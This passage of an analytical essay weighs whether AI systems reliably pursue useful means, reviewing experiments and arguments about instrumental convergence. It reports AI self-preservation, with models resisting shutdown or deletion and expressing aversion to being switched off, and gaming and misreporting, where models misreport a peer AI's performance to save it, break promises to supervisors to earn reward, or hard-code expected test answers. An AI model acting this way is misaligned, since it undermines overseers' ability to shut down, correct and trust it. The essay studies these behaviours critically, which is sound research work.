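That last figure is weak evidence of restraint, because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. In about one in six of the remaining runs, it took the harmful action. The model may usually have failed to reach a decision because it never discovered that the harmful action would help. If so, premise 3 of the convergence argument was false of it, and those runs did not test the instrumental premise. Failure to make progress probably explains less of the rarity of shortcuts in *Instrumental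 Choices*, since those models nearly always finished the task when the rules gave them a way to do it.

### The last round of a game

Researchers can separate an instrumental aversion from a final one by removing the purpose that survival would serve. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked models to play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The goal was to get as many points as possible, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, more human oversight or a chance of deletion. The researchers varied the penalty from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times.

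Most models did not weigh points against penalties in any orderly way. The experiment tested eight models with six kinds of consequence, one of which was a reward of free time for choosing 2. Only 5 of the 48 combinations (10.4%) showed a coherent trade-off, where the model's choices shifted smoothly or switched clearly at some level, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

The researchers then told six of the models that this was the final round. If a model avoids deletion so that it can keep earning points, its aversion should fade in the final round. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no clear response to deletion in either version. For the other five, the table gives the estimated chance of deletion at which each was as likely to take the third point as to give it up.

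| Model | Original game | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 5% |

In four of the five models, the aversion was at least as strong when the game was about to end. GPT-4o also became more averse to human oversight, which would not have affected its score in any round. GPT-5 fits the instrumental explanation better, because it accepted a much higher chance of deletion in the final round. Mikaelson and colleagues base their case for GPT-5 mainly on its response to penalties that restricted its capabilities, which was no longer statistically significant in the final round. This is weaker evidence than the change for deletion, because the estimated effect barely shrank and they asked each final-round question only 10 times, so they could easily have missed an effect of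 that size.

The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the original prompt did not mention any later rounds. A model that thought the game was a single choice already had no reason to save itself for future points, so telling it that the round was the last one did not take such a reason away. The announcement also does not remove reasons from outside the game. A model that wanted to keep helping users could avoid deletion in order to do so, whatever happened to its score. The result counts against one instrumental reason for avoiding deletion, the chance to earn future points, and is what one would expect if the models simply disliked deletion.

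### Conflicting instructions

A better-known experiment suggests that models resist shutdown because they are unsure which instruction to follow. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) uses a set-up based on one by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A model works through mathematics problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown and prevent it from submitting its answers.

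With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately asked for the next problem in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The researchers counted any other step as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit its answers early, so the remaining runs were not necessarily sabotage. Telling the model in advance that it must allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84%. Adding that this instruction took precedence over all the others raised it to 100%, even when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The model also complied in every run where the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini likewise complied in every run with the clarified instructions, and whenever the shutdown came after the task.

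The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Ambiguity explains why the model might put the mathematics first, but interfering with a shutdown also requires the model to infer that being switched off would prevent it from finishing. Its written reasoning fits this account, since whenever it failed to comply it mentioned needing to complete its task or save its progress. Ambiguous instructions and means-end reasoning are therefore compatible explanations, and both probably contributed here.

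A commenter on the post similarly objected that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but cared more about explicit instructions once they had them. One reply distinguished a narrow form of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce. The commenter answered that the narrow form is enough for the convergence thesis, because a model that can reason this way about one task can do so about many.

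The commenter is right that no separate drive is necessary. If models resist shutdown while they have work to do and comply once it is finished, they are treating staying on as a means of finishing it. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to shutdown, which should have appeared when the researchers threatened to wipe the model. A weak aversion could still exist, and the models may not have treated the threat as real. Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it did not comply.

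Similarly, Fortune (2026) reports that a more recent study by another Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. A means-end reasoner with a weaker goal would have less reason to protect itself. Another possible explanation is that prompts that do stress the goal lead a model to play the part of a ruthless agent.

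### Aversions and imitation

Developers can train something like a survival drive into a model directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on single replies that argued against being shut down or replaced. The advocacy carried over when the models were tested in 36 new scenarios, with conversations of up to eight turns. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for staying on but neither refused nor deceived anyone.

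The training replies gave instrumental reasons for the model to stay on, such as unfinished work and everything it had learned about its users. A model can therefore learn to give good reasons of this kind even if they don't affect what it does, so the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is stronger evidence than models' explanations for taking them.

An aversion to shutdown can also appear without any training about shutdown. *Consciousness Cluster* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 600 examples to claim that it was conscious and had feelings. The model began to express sadness about being shut down, discomfort with people monitoring its reasoning and a wish for more autonomy, none of which the examples mentioned. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned from human writing, including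 fiction, what conscious beings tend to want. In the tests, the trained model acted on these preferences only when the researchers invited it to, and they never saw it subvert a task.

Imitation may also explain why models protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues gave eight models tasks that, if done properly, would get another AI system shut down. All eight sometimes acted to save it, for example by misreporting its performance, though nobody had asked them to and it went against the task. They did this more often for systems that had cooperated with them in the past, at rates of up to 99%.

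Saving the other system interfered with the goal these models had been working on, so it was not a means to that goal. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, replaced the AI system with a human employee who would be fired, and four models protected the employee to about the same extent. This looks more like ordinary loyalty or reluctance to do harm than an attempt to keep an ally for some later purpose. Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting either patterns learned from human data or "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". The replication did not identify the cause.

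How often a model expresses convergent reasoning also depends on its stage of training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) put the same 76 questions, on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. Another language model judged the answers. Before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, 25.0% of replies expressed some kind of convergent reasoning. The figure rose to 46.1% early in that training and fell to 11.8% by the end.

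The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the replies there, but the fall below the starting level is better supported. If such answers came from a general disposition to take useful means, one might expect training that rewards success to strengthen them steadily. Instead, they seem more like a way of talking that some kinds of training encourage and others suppress. But the test measured only what the model wrote, so it may have little bearing on what an agent with tools would do.

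### Resisting shutdown without the premise

A system could therefore resist shutdown even if the instrumental premise were false of it. Suppose training has left the archive system with a habit of disabling its off switch whenever an operator approaches. It does this even when a colleague is certain to finish the catalogue, and even after the last entry is complete. Otherwise it is as passive as before, and it ignores tools that it knows it needs. Its operators still have a problem, and the system may be as hard to switch off as a perfectly rational one that wants to keep cataloguing.

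But this system does not support the convergence argument, because its resistance does not depend on whether staying on is useful. To predict what it will do, you have to know how people trained it. Giving it a new goal would leave the habit of resisting in place, and training away the habit would not change how likely it is to acquire a second server.

A trained aversion to shutdown is also compatible with the instrumental premise. If avoiding shutdown is one of the system's final goals, and the system reliably takes the means to its ends, it may plan carefully to stay on, copy useful strategies from people and gather resources to protect itself. Such a system satisfies the premise, which makes it far more dangerous than one that resists shutdown only out of habit. But because survival is one of its final goals, its resistance is not an example of different goals converging on the same means.

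What developers should do also depends on why a model resists shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when its instructions put shutdown first, as one would expect if it had been protecting its task. That instruction may fail with a model that treats avoiding deletion as an end in itself, and letting such a model finish its work before shutdown would not help either.

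## Whether more capable systems will satisfy the principle

The archive system resists shutdown out of habit because of the training it happened to get, and a more capable successor might be quite different. Proponents of the convergence thesis expect more capable systems to take the means to their ends more reliably than today's systems do. They argue for this from the meaning of "intelligence", from a machine's interest in correcting itself, and from the losses that irrational agents suffer. A further argument, that training rewards success, assumes the least about the machine, because people will train it whether or not it is already rational.

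### The meaning of "intelligence"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning in general, so a superintelligence that is hopeless at finding means to its ends is a contradiction in terms. But we can't infer from a definition which machines will fit it. Suppose a company builds a system that makes better discoveries than any human scientist but often fails to act on its own conclusions. We may have reason not to call it superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but that is no reason to expect the company's next system to act on its conclusions more reliably.

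Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the wider case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think this requires *general intelligence*, the sort people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The other premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think this requires *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to given goals. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon hold that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense.

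The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year that the argument survives the distinction. For instance, a defender can use the instrumental sense throughout. A machine good enough at finding means could model people's moral reasoning, since this would help it persuade or outwit them. It could also consider whether its own goal was a good one without acquiring any motive to change it, much as a tobacco company's lawyer may understand the case against smoking without being moved by it. The defender must then show that skill at finding means is enough to overpower humanity, an empirical claim that does not follow from the definition.

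Another ambiguity matters more for the instrumental premise. Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill, and an agent can have a skill without reliably using it. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness separates having a skill from using it by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. Results from tests of a system's best performance are therefore evidence of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but they don't show how often the system will use that intelligence to pursue its ends.

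### Correcting one's own mistakes

Omohundro argues that AI systems will want to be rational. Irrational choices waste a system's resources by its own standards, so a system that can change its own software has a reason to remove whatever causes them.

This is also a convergence argument, with rationality as the convergent means, so it relies on the instrumental premise. Suppose the archive system learns of a patch that would make it act on its conclusions. It has permission to install the patch and concludes that doing so would help with the catalogue. If it generally neglects useful means, it may still not install the patch.

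The argument can still work for a system that starts out only slightly rational. Suppose the archive system acts on only 5% of its chances to install the patch, independently each time, and the patch is permanent. After 50 chances, it will have installed the patch with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. People do something similar when they put the alarm clock across the bedroom at night because they expect to lack the will to get up in the morning. But the system also has to find its own fault and write a patch that works, and an agent that rarely checks its work is likely to write a bad one.

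Omohundro's argument thus gives some reason to expect that a system will become more reliable at acting on its ends if it already does so fairly often and can safely modify itself. A system that never acts on its ends would not modify itself to serve them, so someone else would have to make the change.

### Avoiding sure losses

The best-known argument that irrational agents lose out is the *money pump*. Suppose the archive system has a budget of $1,000 and a scanner of type A. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 to exchange any scanner for one it prefers. A dealer sells it B, then C, then A again. The system now has its original scanner and $997. After 300 rounds it has $100. The dealer can do this only because the system's preferences form a cycle.

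*Coherence arguments* generalize from cases like this. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is open to avoidable losses, so advanced systems will come to obey the axioms. Even if this is right, the conclusion is about whether an agent's preferences are coherent. The dealer profits because the system acts on its preference at every step. A system with the same circular preferences that never acted on them would still have its $1,000. A money pump therefore shows what can happen to an agent that reliably acts on incoherent preferences, but it shows little about an agent that neglects its ends.

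The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will pursue goals in any worrying sense. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts sets out his objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) before answering it. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so learning that a machine maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out anything it might do. Grace's example is a creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground, which maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Similarly, an airline can't claim to have money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, because she may have wanted to visit Paris.

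Grace replies that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on those an observer could invent for it. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it first had for $5. An observer could explain these choices by saying that the assistant enjoys talking to gym salesmen. But if it actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

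According to Grace, this pressure could work in three ways: an agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce agents might favour coherent ones, and coherent agents might beat incoherent ones in competition. She expects an agent that reforms itself to change little, except to become less wasteful. For example, an agent that trades anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a desire for an elaborate sequence of trades. It will then pursue red balls more effectively.

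This reply needs some account of what an agent really prefers, and Grace acknowledges that she doesn't have an exact one. She suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. An agent with preferences in this sense already acts on its ends to some degree. Her argument, like Omohundro's, therefore supports the idea that a modest degree of instrumental rationality will grow, and Shah can accept this. The argument doesn't show that every intelligent system will have preferences to begin with. Grace also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans coherent.

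The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection to the coherence arguments in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorems that people cite show that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. Thornley points out that they do not show that an agent that breaks the axioms must choose something worse than it could have had. For example, suppose the archive system would rather catalogue 1,000 letters than 900, but has no preference between either of these and cataloguing 500 photographs. This violates completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. The system could lose by exchanging the 1,000 letters for the photographs, and then the photographs for the 900 letters. But it can avoid this by refusing any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the 1,000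 letters, it would refuse the 900 and keep the photographs.

The system's preferences are still incomplete, so it is not an expected utility maximizer, but it never ends up with less than it could have kept. Thornley has proposed building agents that lack preferences about when people switch them off. Such an agent could be very good at taking the means to its ends and still have no reason to resist shutdown. Avoiding losses therefore doesn't require an agent to satisfy the most demanding version of the instrumental principle, or to resist shutdown, which is one of the most discussed convergent means.

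Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), likewise concludes that even if we assume advanced AI will avoid exploitation, we can't infer that it will act as if it maximizes expected utility. One difficulty is that an agent can be open to exploitation without ever being exploited. The archive system loses money only if it meets a dealer who knows its preferences, and even then it might notice that it has the same scanner and $30 less, and stop trading. Refusing to deal with that dealer would be much easier for the system than making all its preferences consistent.

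### What rewarding success selects for

Two of Grace's routes do not depend on the agent wanting to improve. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, an automatic *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If taking useful means leads to better scores, training will make the model take them more often, even if it has no interest in becoming more rational.

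Suppose a coding model knows that it should test its programs before submitting them, but does so in only 10% of attempts. Tested programs pass 90% of the time and untested ones 50%. In a simplified version of training, each way of working grows in proportion to its success. After one round, the share of attempts with testing is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5),

or about 17%. After ten rounds it is about 97.5%. The model's knowing-doing gap has almost closed.

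The *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same result. In its simplest form it says that

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Let *z* be 1 if the model tests its program and 0 otherwise, and let *w* be the success rate for that way of working. The change in the average of *z* equals the covariance of *z* and *w* divided by the average of *w*. In the first round this is 0.036/0.54, or about 7 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In one test, the reward for an action depended on its quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an unrelated trait correlated with quality. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the changes closely matched the equation.

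A trait can spread because it accompanies success, whether or not it contributes to it. This complicates the argument from training. A model that runs tests because it has worked out that they would help earns the same reward on ordinary tasks as a model that runs them by reflex. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a description of a robot with a similar reflex, which grabs trash when it detects it near the centre of its view. Training on trash collection could strengthen this reflex without giving the robot a goal of keeping the place clean. Only a new situation, such as a locked bin, would show whether the robot had that goal or just the reflex.

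Varied training favours general reasoning over task-specific habits. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at one task, a habit that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to be reinforced. If those attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, each such habit has only ten chances, while the general practice of working out what would help can still be reinforced on all 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a toy model of *reward-seeking*, the pursuit of whatever the grader rewards. The less likely the model was to reason this way at the start, the more varied its training had to be before such reasoning took over, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general mathematical account of the pressures that make traits spread. Arguments about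 these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the paper aims to provide measurements that can test them.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents claimed that graders reward one style of programming while users or developers prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the claims. Both copies then received the same task. The more their programming styles differed in line with what each had been taught that graders prefer, the more the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what would earn reward.

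On average, this difference grew over the training run. It also appeared in a test of honesty, in which Højmark and colleagues measured how often the model broke a promise to a supervisor. The model promised not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool for its task.

| Stage of training | Documents say graders reward finishing the task | Documents say graders reward honesty |
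|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This experiment comes close to testing the step from belief to action that the instrumental premise describes. The researchers changed only what the model believed about how to earn reward, which shifted its behaviour by 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 points earlier. The model often explicitly linked this belief to its action in its reasoning.

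But the increase could mean either that training made the model better at taking the means to its ends or that it made reward more important to the model as an end. The tests that set users against developers, with no grader involved, showed little change. This suggests that the model did not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes, although the result would be the same if it had come to care more about both parties equally. The researchers also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

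The increase may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Another study, discussed in the last section, found that an Olmo model talked less about convergent means as this training progressed. However, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that routinely write the expected answers into their code or train on the test questions to score well. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the pursuit of a motive.

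Training also rewards a means only if it improves the result before the grader scores it. A coding model that copied itself to another server would not score better on its current task, so training puts no direct pressure on it to do so. The prediction that it would copy itself assumes that it learned a general disposition to take useful means and applies it to means that were never useful in training. Training on varied tasks makes this more likely, but developers can also penalize some means, such as breaking into other systems. A model might learn from this that such means are not worth the risk, or it might acquire a goal of avoiding them.

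### Whether next-word prediction prevents it

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of scaling could make a language model perfectly rational. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, then outputs either the most probable word or a random choice weighted by these probabilities. Goldstein attributes the problem to the difference between picking the most probable answer and picking the most valuable act.

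Suppose a model has to choose between the acts A, B and C, two at a time. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C (best first), and 0.2 to each of B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, so the model picks A over B. It also picks B over C and C over A, each with a total of 0.6. Its choices form a cycle, so a dealer could use it as a money pump, as with the archive system.

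A similar problem affects bets. Let A and B be events that can't both happen. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, 0.3 to the view that they are 10% and 20% likely, and 0.3 to the view that they are 20% and 10% likely. When asked how likely an event is, the model gives its most probable answer, which is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", the first view implies 70% and the other two imply 30%, so the model answers 30%. It will therefore pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens, pay $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. It owes anything it wins on the first two bets to the buyer of the third, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure between the three views would average them, giving 21%, 25% and 46%, and would avoid this guaranteed loss because the first two numbers add up to the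 third.

Goldstein accepts that a model could escape by answering all the questions in one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. He suggests that people might keep conversations short to make AI safer, or even use money pumps to drain a rogue system's resources. But an agent working on a long task can usually see its earlier decisions, or can write them in a file and read them later, and consistency within the task may be all it needs to pursue a dangerous plan.

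Goldstein's argument also requires the model's probabilities to be fairly spread out. If one ranking has a probability above 0.5, a model that always gives the most probable answer will follow that ranking in every comparison, and the cycle disappears. He expects the probabilities to stay spread out because developers train models to predict varied human writing and training penalizes extreme predictions. He adds in a note that training on human feedback doesn't affect the argument, since the model still chooses its output by probability.

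This seems right about how the model produces its output but doubtful about the spread. When developers reward a model for succeeding at a task, it gets no extra reward for matching the variety of human answers. In the coding example, ten rounds of training raised the probability of testing from 10% to 97.5%. Rewarding profit in a trading game would likewise make the model more likely to choose in ways that don't go in circles. Developers often add a penalty that keeps some of the original spread, so a trained agent may never be perfectly coherent. But if it follows a single ranking 99% of the time, a dealer will persuade it to trade its favourite option for something worse only about once in a hundred offers. Goldstein's argument is therefore much better evidence that such agents will fall short of the ideal than that they will be too irrational to worry about.

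The argument is also more about whether a model's choices are coherent with each other than about how a preference leads to an act. Goldstein connects the two through the attribution problem. He suggests that if a model's choices fit together too badly, it may not have beliefs and desires. Premise 2 of the convergence argument would then be false, and the instrumental premise would not apply.

### The "Hot Mess" study

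If more capable models still fail, it matters whether they fail by pursuing the wrong thing or by pursuing nothing in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which of these becomes more common as models improve. They give a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts. The *bias* is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and the *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. Then

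error = bias² + variance,

and *error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

The table shows this calculation for a four-option question whose correct answer is A. It uses the squared distance between answers, one of three versions of the measure the researchers tried. All three gave similar results.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
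|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise C, D or B equally often | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the model's median for that question were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

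The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend, on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger versions of these models, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

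They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. In their view, variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Allowing more reasoning reduced it slightly in most of the models. Averaging several attempts at a question also reduced it, but an agent that acts in the world often can't go back and try again.

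A critical essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model whose errors are tiny but mostly random counts as highly incoherent, and a broken one that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. In the table, the model that is right 90% of the time scores worse than the one that guesses. The third row shows a more serious problem if answer B stands for the model secretly copying itself to another server. A model that does this in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, even though it misbehaves in the same way each time, possibly for the same reason.

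The essay also argues that most of the results on model size suggest that larger models are more coherent, and that small models in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim. A commenter added that the best strategy is sometimes to vary one's behaviour, as in poker, so a perfect player could look incoherent. One of the study's authors agreed with some of the criticism, proposed the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency", and accepted that parts of the text overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

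Another commenter defended the study's relevance, arguing that if training produced a powerful planner with a wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time, because it would know which act served its goal and have no reason to choose at random. Variable failures would then be some evidence against such a planner. This argument is reasonable for a model that fails often, but weak for one that rarely fails or that misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught.

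Error-incoherence has another drawback as a test of the instrumental premise, because it compares a model's runs with one another and not with what the model believes and wants. If a model knows it should measure each block more than once but never does, its runs are perfectly consistent, yet it violates the instrumental principle in all of them. Inconsistent runs may also involve no violation, since a model may take a different sensible route to its goal each time. The study's most secure finding, that errors become less consistent over longer runs, is still relevant to plans with many steps, because one lapse in an unexpected place can ruin them.

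### Day-long software tasks

The study tested models from mid-2025. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A commenter on the critical essay made a similar point about METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The commenter argued that companies compete to build systems that stay on course for longer, and that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable agents are less coherent.

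A task of this length may take hundreds of steps. If an agent had to get all 200 steps of a task right and succeeded at each 95% of the time, it would finish about once in 29,000 attempts. To finish half the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time. Agents that often finish such tasks must therefore make very few serious mistakes or correct most of those they make. When a program fails, they have to notice the failure, look for the cause, change the code and run it again, all as means to the end the user gave them. An agent that regularly saw what would help but did something else would be unlikely to finish.

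This is consistent with the finding about long runs, because an agent can fail much less often than its predecessors while a larger share of its remaining failures are random. Grace's routes also help to explain the progress, since developers train agents to finish tasks and customers choose the ones that do. But an agent can recover from lapses unusually easily in software, because tests reveal its mistakes and it can usually undo a change. The means it needs, such as searching the code and running the tests, are also the ones that training has most often rewarded. An agent could be highly reliable with these and much less reliable with a means its training never called for, such as making sure nobody switches it off overnight.

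## Whether today's violations weaken the argument

Current agents reliably take useful means in some kinds of work and neglect them in others. Whether this neglect counts against the convergence argument depends on how one reads it. On the *conditional reading*, a system with suitable goals will seek convergent means if it is instrumentally rational. On the *predictive reading*, the systems people build will in fact seek them.

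### The conditional and predictive readings

Gallow and Tarsney work mostly on the conditional reading, because they assume that an agent is rational and ask what follows. Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure to take the measurements it said it needed is therefore no counterexample to their results, which cover only agents that meet that assumption.

But the theorem alone can't tell a surveyor what she will measure, because she also needs to know that her ground is flat enough. Similarly, the conditional claim predicts nothing about a machine until someone adds that the machine meets the condition. Let R be the claim that a certain system satisfies the instrumental principle. The probability that the system seeks some convergent means is then

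P(seeks) = P(seeks | R) · P(R) + P(seeks | not R) · P(not R).

The conditional reading concerns only P(seeks | R), the probability that a system seeks the means if it satisfies the principle. Suppose this is 50%, and a system that doesn't satisfy the principle has a 10% chance of seeking the means anyway, perhaps out of habit. If R is 80% likely, the overall probability that the system seeks the means is 42%. If R is only 20% likely, it is 18%. Evidence that models neglect useful means can lower this overall probability without changing the 50%.

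Warnings about AI depend on reading the argument as a forecast of how AI systems will behave. Thorstad notes that fear of an AI catastrophe has already influenced policy, for example by leading the British government to hold an international summit in 2023, and he asks for an argument strong enough to justify so much concern. Hägele and colleagues also have this predictive reading in mind when they point out that the usual story of an AI seizing power assumes that the AI has the wrong objective and that it remains a coherent optimizer over a long period. Developers have to train language models both to act as optimizers and to do what people intend, and Hägele and colleagues think it is unclear which of these properties will prove more robust.

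### How far to revise the forecast

None of the writers discussed so far puts a number on what the violations show, so the figures here are only illustrative. Let S be the hypothesis that the AI systems capable of catastrophe will reliably satisfy the instrumental principle, and suppose someone starts out 80% confident of S. Let E be the violations that researchers have found in current models. Bayes' rule gives

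new odds of S = old odds of S × P(E | S) / P(E | not S).

The old odds are 4 to 1, or 80% confidence in S. If the violations are twice as likely when S is false, the ratio is 0.5, the new odds are 2 to 1, and confidence falls to 67%. If they are slightly more likely when S is false, with a ratio of 0.9, confidence falls to 78%. The table also shows other starting points and a much lower ratio.

| Confidence in S beforehand | After, ratio 0.9 | After, ratio 0.5 | After, ratio 0.1 |
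|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

The forecast changes less. With the earlier figures of 50% and 10%, the probability that a dangerous system seeks the means falls from 42% to 37% if the ratio is 0.5, and to 41% if it is 0.9.

The ratio depends on how surprising the violations would be if S were true. Nearly all learner drivers stall the car, including those who go on to drive well, so a stall in the first lesson is weak evidence of how someone will drive in ten years, while a stall in the tenth year is much stronger evidence. Similarly, the violations matter more if today's models are close in kind to the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

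Thane Ruthenis denies that they are close in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI as broadly capable as people.) On this view, the classic worries concern machines that model the world and plot to change it, as people do, and language models don't do this. Studying language models to learn about such machines would be like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a debate with a human. Ruthenis worries that researchers will correctly conclude that current systems are safe, later make a small change that removes some limitation, and fail to notice that their reasons for that conclusion no longer hold. If this is right, the ratio is close to 1 and the violations are almost no evidence about S.

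A reviewer of the essay thought this went too far, arguing that existing systems can do so much that they probably capture some of the key algorithms of the human brain. Events since 2023 support the reviewer. Ruthenis expected that language models would never make stellar scientific discoveries, but these models have since settled famous open problems in mathematics. Ruthenis could reply that developers now train them with much more reinforcement learning. If so, the models in recent experiments may not belong to the class the essay called safe, which would make their behaviour more relevant to S.

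The ratio also moves towards 1 when an experiment's result has an explanation that would apply whether or not S is true, as many of the apparent violations do. For example, a model that had to answer with a single letter may never have worked out which action was better, and its successor could be perfectly rational once it had room to reason. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that Hägele and colleagues' experimental results can't support conclusions about the models if they also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with them.

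The ratios from different experiments can be multiplied together only if the results are independent. Five independent results with a ratio of 0.9 would lower the probability of S from 80% to 70%, but if all five reflect one feature of how developers currently train models, they should lower it little more than one result would. Improvements are also evidence, such as the more reliable tool use that Li and colleagues found in a model trained to reason. If such improvements are 1.5 times as likely when S is true as when it is false, and the violations have a ratio of 0.5, together they lower the odds of S from 4:1 to 3:1, or 75%.

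### Whether an unreliable system can be dangerous

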